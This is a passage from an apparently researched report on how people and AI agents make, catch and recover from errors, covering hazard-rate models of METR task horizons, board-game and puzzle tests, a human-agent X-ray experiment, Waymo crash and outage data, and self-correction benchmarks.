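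*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) stopped assuming a constant hazard rate because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The new curve also fit better, but that alone didn't persuade him, since adding a parameter always improves the fit.

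Ord estimates that κ is close to 0.6 for most models and changed little as models improved. Their progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate throughout a task. Between the early versions of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about ninetyfold, while κ showed no clear trend.

The results for Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's first time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A Weibull curve through those two points would have a κ of about 0.48, and Ord had expected the model to look more like a person. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a κ typical of AI agents and an overall hazard rate close to that of people. Ord suspects this result is noise, because there is little data for any one model.

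### The same horizon with different shapes

Suppose three workers, human or artificial, all have a 50% horizon of four hours and differ only in κ.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

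A lower κ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The worker with a κ of 0.37 completes five times as many 16-hour tasks as the one with a constant hazard rate, but fails twice as many one-hour tasks. This casts doubt on the idea that a low κ reflects good error correction, because someone who is better at repairing mistakes shouldn't do worse on short tasks.

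The last row is an extrapolation, and its figure for people is absurd. No meaningful task takes 0.15 seconds, and professionals can surely do many ten-second jobs with fewer than one failure in a hundred. The fitted κ depends mostly on the middle of the data, where success is neither rare nor nearly certain, and the formula then assumes the same shape where there is little or no evidence. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

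The choice of formula also matters. METR's logistic curve can be written as S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), and Ord reports that it fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. But the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. This ratio depends on the fitted values. For example, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 has a 99% horizon of 12 seconds, while a logistic curve with the same 50% horizon and the same steepness at that point has a 99% horizon of just under a minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

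This leaves forecasts of high reliability very uncertain. If horizons keep doubling every seven months and each curve keeps its shape, it will take 3.6 years to get from the agent in the example to one that succeeds at four-hour tasks 99% of the time under a constant hazard rate, 4.6 years under that logistic curve, and 5.9 years under the Weibull curve with κ at 0.6. All three curves give the same success rate for today's agent on four-hour tasks.

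### What repair does to the curve

Even if κ were known exactly, it wouldn't measure how well an agent repairs its errors. If an agent makes λ errors per hour, repairs a constant share q of them and fails when it leaves one unrepaired, its hazard rate is constant at λ(1 − q), so κ is 1 whatever q is.

Repairing more errors lengthens the horizon rather than changing κ. With one error an hour, an agent that repairs 80% of its errors has a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours, and one that repairs 90% has a horizon of 6.9 hours. The flat trend in κ is therefore not evidence against newer models repairing a larger share of their errors than older ones did. The same reasoning weakens Ord's original inference that a constant hazard rate points to poor recovery.

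Repair would push κ below 1 only if an agent repaired a growing share of its errors as the task went on. People might do this as they get to know an unfamiliar program and learn what its normal output looks like. They might also make fewer errors once they know it, which would lower the hazard rate without any repair. The evidence on how errors spread suggests the opposite for agents, because errors get harder to undo as later work builds on them and can make some models more likely to err again.

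### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hazard rate can also fall without any change in the worker. Suppose half of a set of tasks carry a constant risk of 1 failure per hour and the other half a constant risk of 0.1. The average risk at the start is 0.55 failures per hour. After three hours, the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks but only about a quarter of the easy ones, so easy tasks make up 94% of those it hasn't failed. The average risk among the remaining tasks is 0.16 failures per hour, 71% lower than at the start, even though the risk within each task stayed constant and the agent corrected no errors.

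Ord raised this possibility for agents in 2025, when he also made the point about pooling people of different ability. In his 2026 note, he accepts that the hazard rate falls but doesn't return to this possibility.

METR's tasks vary a great deal in how hard they are for agents, even at the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. If the fitted curve captured each task's true chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Much of what looks like chance on the curve is therefore a stable difference between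 tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to five hours. This would also make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, for reasons unrelated to error handling.

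Ruiqi Zhao supported the mixture objection with a proof that whenever METR's logistic curve has a β of 1 or less, a suitable mix of tasks with constant hazard rates reproduces it exactly. So does a mix of tasks in which the hazard rate rises as the agent works. The same holds for any Weibull curve with a κ of 1 or less. Measuring the curve more precisely with more data of this kind therefore can't show whether the hazard rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises. In a simulation with a constant hazard rate within each task and a wide spread of difficulty, the usual fit gave a κ of 0.53, which is lower than the values Hamilton found for most AI agents.

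### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent several times on the same task can help separate differences in risk between tasks from changes in risk during a task. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, a single run succeeds on 40% of tasks that are three hours long. If every task had that same 40% chance, two runs on the same task would both succeed 16% of the time. Instead, both succeed 28% of the time, because the successes are concentrated on the easy tasks.

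A single run on six-hour tasks from the same mixture also succeeds 28% of the time, because with a constant hazard rate, getting through three hours twice is exactly as risky as getting through six hours once, whether the task is easy or hard. If the hazard rate fell within each task, the second three hours would be safer than the first, and the success rate would drop to 28% only on tasks longer than six hours. If the hazard rate rose, the success rate would drop to 28% on tasks shorter than six hours.

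Ruiqi Zhao measured this distance in doublings of task length, using METR's published runs. A distance of 1 means the hazard rate is constant, a larger distance means it falls, and a smaller one means it rises. The main analyses covered dozens of models and many ways of choosing the tasks, and none gave a 95% interval entirely above 1. The evidence for a falling hazard rate therefore disappears once the analysis accounts for the variety of tasks. Most of the intervals are wide, however, so this doesn't prove that the rate never falls.

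For the strongest models, the estimates tend to suggest that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. The table gives some results on METR's larger suite. The last column compares only runs that METR started at different times.

| Model | Distance, all pairs of runs (95% interval) | Distance, runs from different batches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 (0.27–0.76) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 (0.21–0.56) | too few runs |
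| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 (0.20–0.99) | too few runs |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.54 (0.30–0.92) | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 (0.29–0.93) | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

Runs from the same batch could agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared fault in the testing system, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise. The last column therefore compares only runs from different batches. On the original suite, the five strongest models all stayed below 1 in this comparison. On the larger suite, only three of the five models with enough data did. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 1. Together, these results are at best suggestive of a rising hazard rate.

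The method also assumes the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If it isn't, the distance can shift in either direction.

### Longer tasks and harder tasks

A more basic problem with reading any of these curves as a record of risk over time is that METR's data contain only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, not when it went wrong. An agent that misreads the instructions in the first minute of a 16-hour task counts as a failure at 16 hours.

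Estimating a hazard rate from such data requires assuming that a 16-hour task is like a four-hour task that continues for another 12 hours. METR's choice of tasks makes this doubtful. METR looks for coherent tasks that nobody could trivially split up, and it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. Someone who fails the 16-hour task might have been unable to do it however carefully they worked.

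The same ambiguity affects Zhao's result. A distance below 1 could mean that errors accumulate as an agent works. It could equally mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as risky for an agent from the start.

Evidence on when errors occur doesn't resolve this either. The decisive errors in the failed terminal runs described earlier tended to come early, which suggests that the risk starts high and then falls. But many of those agents kept working long after they had effectively failed, and the longer a run continues after an error, the earlier the error appears as a share of the run. Calculating a hazard rate would also require knowing how many runs, including successful ones, were still on course at each step.

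### How METR timed people

The human κ of 0.37 is based on few attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four METR contractors typically attempted each task. The contractors have about five years' experience on average, and most attended a leading university. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable time from these attempts, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

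The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, where people's advantage is supposed to appear. The human curve that Ord examined comes from METR's original suite, in which METR had timed people on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The larger suite has 31 such tasks, but METR timed people on just five of them. A few unusual tasks or unusually persistent people could account for much of the curve's slow decline.

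METR also used the same human attempts to estimate both a task's length and the human success rate. Suppose four engineers try a task, and only the most skilled finishes, in two hours. The task goes into the data as a two-hour task with a 25% success rate, although most engineers would have needed much longer. Enough cases like this would lower the human success rate on tasks recorded as short, flatten the curve and reduce κ, even if nobody corrected an error. The agents' curves use the same task lengths, but those lengths don't depend on which agents succeeded, so the distortion could easily differ between people and agents.

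Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and drawn largely from METR's own peers. A more skilled sample would mostly change the measured lengths, which would affect the headline horizons more than κ. Pooling matters more for κ, because the curve for people combines the results of many individuals, whereas each AI model has its own curve. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may therefore come from comparing a group of people with a single model. The repeated-run method could in principle test this, but the same people would have to attempt equivalent tasks many times without remembering them.

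Working conditions also affected the comparison. METR asked people to finish as quickly as they could, in an unfamiliar setting and with no more context than the agents had. In their normal work, most professionals know their systems and can take the time to check for mistakes. Few of the tasks had a penalty for a single mistake, so both people and agents could often try again until something worked. Both curves might look quite different on tasks where one wrong action can't be undone.

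### A check outside METR's suite

Figures from OpenAI offer a rough comparison with more recent agents on real work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

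If the typical task length doubles from one band to the next, a constant hazard rate would make the success rate on the longer tasks the square of the rate on the shorter ones, which is 21% now and 5% in March. The actual declines between bands are much smaller and correspond to a κ of about 0.44 now and 0.47 in March, closer to Hamilton's value for people than to his values for agents. Success on the longer band nearly tripled, but κ barely changed, much as in METR's data.

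The figures for OpenAI's agents mix easy and hard work, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones. Staff also choose what to delegate, and they may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the kinds of task they assign as the models improved. The figures therefore do not establish that the agents correct their errors almost as people do.

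### Watching one task at several lengths

A better test would keep the kind of work the same and vary only the amount. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, comes close because every addition is equally hard. The risk of a new error rose over the turns, but adding numbers gives a model little chance to find and fix its mistakes.

Ruiqi Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same realistic task. Researchers could also plant errors at chosen points to separate the effects of task difficulty, earlier mistakes and the agent's ability to recover. If people worked through the same portions with the same planted errors, researchers could test directly whether people's risk of failure falls faster than agents' and whether repairing errors is the reason.

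## People and AI compared on the same work

Without an experiment like the one Ruiqi Zhao proposes, the best evidence comes from a few settings where people and AI have done the same work. These comparisons avoid the problems with κ, but most record only results, not who noticed or fixed more mistakes.

### Learning a board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a test of learning, the last step in error management. Each model played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness, either 10 or 30 times, depending on the setting. It had the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and the researchers encouraged it to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the model could experiment freely in the earlier ones.

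Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 barely improved over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of 21 objectives.

The main tactical weakness of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was taking too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. The expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, so a day lasts about 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, and a day lasts about five rounds. The two models lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted about eight rounds, often because they pursued an objective before dealing with the creatures that were harming them.

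The models also experimented very little. Players build their own deck before each game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its last few practice games to reach the ones that counted.

A strategy guide written by an experienced player raised the models' scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later replaced it with a step-by-step guide, which raised scores by more. So the models can use some lessons they don't work out for themselves.

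This comparison has little data on people. The score of 20 comes from one player's recollection of a recent game, and Epoch AI notes that mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. It guesses that beginners would achieve 0 to 8 objectives, and that the models beat many beginners at first. Nobody has yet published how quickly people improve. The test is good evidence that these models, which newer releases have since overtaken, didn't learn from their mistakes in this game, but much weaker evidence of how far people would have got in 30 attempts.

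### Holding on to a wrong theory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026, although at least two people without special training had solved each of the 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then examined 160 of the two models' runs to see why they failed.

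In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking would teleport its character. The game required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level was so simple that the model won it in 37 actions anyway. It treated the win as proof of its theory without checking why its plan had worked. On the second level, it clicked on one target after another and never recovered.

GPT-5.5 tended to fail in the opposite way. In another game it correctly worked out that movements were mirrored, but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong and never acted on the right idea. Dropping theories more readily would have helped Opus 4.7 in the first game, but not GPT-5.5 in this one.

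The scores measure only success. The analysis of the runs covers error handling, but only by the models, so we don't know how often the people also started with a wrong theory or what made them abandon it. People can get stuck on a wrong theory, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Also, "at least two people solved it" doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out how many tried.

### One scientist and a team of agents

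*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how people and AI handle errors on the same work. One scientist directed a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents in mapping films of tiny crystals at an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A lead agent gave work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

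The work took three sessions and more than 50 hours. The researchers kept every message, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, later traced who had introduced each error, who had caught it and who had fixed it. It found 392 corrections and could identify who had made the error for 356 of them. The table gives totals for all three sessions.

| Who made the error | Errors | Caught by the one who made it | Caught by another agent | Caught by the scientist |
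|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 75 | 27 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 80 | 26 |

The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most of these were slips, misread facts or poor estimates, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value ten times too large or too small. An agent could often find them by looking at the files.

The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 errors, often by noticing something on a plot that made no sense. In one case, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, and one of the specialists then repaired the code. The scientist reported making only one fix in all three sessions.

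The audit includes only errors that somebody caught, so none of these numbers is a detection rate. They also don't show that the scientist was more careful than the agents, because the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text and so had far fewer chances to make an error. The counts are approximate, since a person who rechecked samples of the audit accepted between 62% and 86% of the reconstructed sequences. They do show that correcting errors was often shared work. At least two participants were involved in 63% of the corrections, and the same participant made, caught and fixed the error in only 9%.

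### Crash rates of driverless cars

Of the tasks in which a mistake can kill someone, driving has the best-measured comparison between people and AI. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its driving system is very different from an agent built on a language model, so its results are weak evidence of how such agents would perform. But they are an example of a machine doing dangerous work at scale, with outcomes that researchers can count.

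Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

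The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since made an independent comparison. This is difficult mainly because until June 2025 Waymo had to report even trivial contact, whereas people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each. That left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where the driverless cars didn't yet operate.

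Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes and 61% lower for side-on and angled collisions. Its cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often, based on only two crashes. Other cars rear-ended Waymo's about 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports the company's own figures for 271.3 million miles of driving up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes with a reported injury to the number expected if people had driven the same distance in the same places.

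| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The smallest reduction in the table is in front-to-rear crashes, probably because a car can do little to stop another from running into it.

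### How far to trust the human benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's estimate is higher largely because of two reasonable adjustments. Waymo adds crashes that people didn't report and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Its cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by IIHS's estimate and 90% fewer by Waymo's own.

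Both benchmarks describe average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Insurance claims suggest that only a small part of the gap comes from comparing Waymo's modern cars with older ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

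Injury figures make Waymo's cars look safer than they are because many of them have nobody aboard who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. But empty cars don't explain the lower number of crashes.

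Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one.

A crash rate, like any success rate, reflects both avoiding errors and recovering from them. Jang found that when two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car was standing still at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Driverless cars may often stop when they detect danger, which would be a form of error management, or they may just spend more time stopped. The crash reports don't show which, and they leave out every error that didn't cause a crash.

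### When the car can't decide

A Waymo car that isn't sure what to do can stop and send a question to a remote assistance worker. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. This is usually quick, but someone has to be free to answer.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But in some cases a car requested confirmation from a person before going. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that these requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm and that answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service just before 6 pm.

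During San Francisco's December power outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the cars eventually drove on by themselves, but after the others, people had to move them. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that people moved more than 60 cars by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco's own filing lists three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

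Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He thought the company had failed to plan for so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service earlier.

Staffing based on an average day fails when one problem affects every car at once. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every four hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Two people could just about handle those 200 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car request help five times an hour, the 4,000 hourly requests would take 34 people to answer.

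Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests from its cars, and it can mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer. This should prevent the same problem from recurring, but the cars will also cross more dark intersections without a person's confirmation.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, traces this to a software update. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars then wrongly classified themselves as being in the way.

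The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 cars. Police had issued 12 citations by then. The errors had caused no crashes, so they don't appear in any crash rate, although each one put children at risk.

The problem continued after the update. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reports that a worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Talk1370, a local radio station, reports another illegal pass on 25 March.

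In the January case, the car handled its uncertainty well by stopping and asking, but the remote worker who was supposed to prevent an error caused one. Remote workers see only what the cameras show and may have many requests to answer. As with the human checkers described earlier, adding a person doesn't guarantee a correct check.

### Why a safer driver can still need people

Crash rates and requests for help measure different things. A self-driving car that stops in uncertain situations turns some possible crashes into delays, so its crash rate falls even if it never learns to handle those situations and someone else still has to. A human driver at a traffic light that has lost power is more likely than the car to get through without help, but also more likely to misjudge a gap in traffic and cause a crash.

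Waymo's crash rate also reflects the whole operation, including the remote workers, the crews who collect stranded cars and the engineers who correct the software. Nobody has measured how often the cars would crash without them. People also handle much of the response after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child at low speed in Santa Monica, the car braked and stopped in its lane. According to an NTSB report, a remote worker then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

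This arrangement works only where stopping is fairly safe. A taxi that waits for two minutes does little harm in a quiet street but may do a lot in front of a fire engine. Many software agents can pause more safely, since pausing before deleting a database usually only delays the user. Others, such as one controlling a power plant, may have no harmless way to stop.

### Where AI does better

AI has a clear advantage over the average person in routine driving. A driverless car is never drunk, tired or distracted, and most situations on the road are familiar to it. In the X-ray experiment, agents were also good at catching a person's slips by checking them against files and measurements. People did better in unfamiliar games, where they had to work out the rules themselves. The scientist in the X-ray experiment also noticed implausible results that the agents had accepted.

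Familiarity explains only part of this. Stopped school buses are common, but both an updated driving system and a remote worker made a mistake with one. The X-ray agents caught many errors in work that was new to them, perhaps because they could check one another's claims against the instrument's records.

People and AI systems also differ in how they learn from errors. A driver ticketed for passing a school bus may be more careful next time, but other drivers learn nothing from it. The models playing Earthborne Rangers learned almost nothing even from their own games. Shared software let Waymo's engineers correct more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, but it had also spread the fault to all of them in the same way.

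Only the X-ray study counted who caught which errors, and its person and agents had different jobs. The evidence supports the claim that AI outperforms people on some whole tasks, including a dangerous one, but not yet the claim that either is better at noticing and repairing the same mistakes. For an organisation deciding whether to automate a job, the fairest comparison is between the whole automated operation and the whole human one, including the people who step in on both sides.

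## Whether newer models recover from more of their errors

Newer AI models complete more tasks than older ones. To show that they are also better at repairing their errors, researchers would have to count both errors and repairs in an older agent and a newer one, and few have done so. The longest record comes from a simpler setting, in which a model answers a question and then can revise its answer.

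### Revising an answer without new information

In 2023 several groups reported that language models answered better after reviewing their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that some of the best-known gains depended on information a model wouldn't have in practice. The earlier researchers had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

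Huang and colleagues removed that help and asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on the maths, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When the researchers instead used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was right.

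Lower accuracy after revision doesn't mean that a model repairs nothing. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates repairs from new damage. If a is the accuracy before revision, R the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)·R − a·H.

Asking a model to revise all its answers can lower its accuracy if most of them are already right, because it has few errors to correct and may spoil some of the right answers. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, corrected 48.1% of its wrong maths answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 86.0%. A stronger model that started at 95% would lose about 1.6 percentage points if it corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates.

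In 2026, revising answers without new information still often made models less accurate. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three sets of questions each, and revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. These results can't show a trend between generations, because the models ran under different settings. In one case, a length limit cut off about half of a reasoning model's first attempts.

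### What training in long reasoning changed

Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and much of their training rewards reaching the right result. They can therefore drop a bad idea before committing to it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears to be their own. Tsui put the same error in the user's message in one version of a problem and in the model's own unfinished answer in the other. If P_user and P_own are the model's chances of still reaching the right answer in the two versions, its blind spot is

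B = 1 − P_own / P_user.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, so they corrected an error in their own answer only about a third as often as the same error from a user. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89.4% of the time with its reasoning switched on and 4.5% with it switched off. Adding "Wait" after the error raised its score without reasoning to 79.3%, which means the model could already correct most of these errors but rarely did so unprompted.

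Tsui traces this to the training examples. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections shrank its blind spot by 76%. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that models without this training corrected some of the slips that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability models already have.

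The effect on real errors is probably smaller. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to catch, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

These tests also involve a single answer, whereas an agent has to detect and undo changes outside its own text. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from the self-conditioning effect in the running-total experiment, but in the tests with faulty tools described earlier, reasoning models detected fewer faults than closely related models.

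### How METR classified failures

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read a random sample of failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version from November 2023, and by the newer o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They identified one main cause for each failure.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
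| Abandoning the task or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 repeated a failed action in more than a third of its failures, while o1 did so in only two of its failures. METR gives similar examples from other models. GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash into a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, also introduced errors into a file, duplicating code and getting the indentation wrong, but after several failed edits it rewrote the whole file and succeeded. METR lists the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons, along with greater reliability, better logical reasoning and better tool use.

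The scaffold may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 ran in a simple loop that carried out whichever command the model produced. The scaffold for o1 had the model propose six commands and score each twice, then ran the one with the best average score. An agent that chooses among six options is less likely to repeat a failed command, whichever model it uses. Some of METR's examples also come from tasks its researchers picked because newer models did much better on them, so the examples can't show how common such recoveries were.

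The category that grew also involves error handling, since it includes runs in which the agent submitted its work without checking it. The newer agent was less likely to get stuck on an error it could see, but half of its failures came from stopping too soon, often before it had the information it needed. METR notes that o1's failures were on harder tasks, which could have caused some of the increase.

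### Two Claude models on the same desktop tasks

Duan and colleagues counted errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. Their dataset, ReInBench, covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs that others had recorded. The desktop runs come from OSWorld and include work in browsers, documents and spreadsheets, and the web runs come from a separate set of tasks.

Two AI models independently marked the errors in each run. Three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. For each error, they specified what would have to appear in the record for it to count as resolved. Several failed attempts to repair one error counted as a single error, and an error that came back after a repair counted as a new one. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them.

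| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors per run | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 1.01 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 0.79 | 60.9% |
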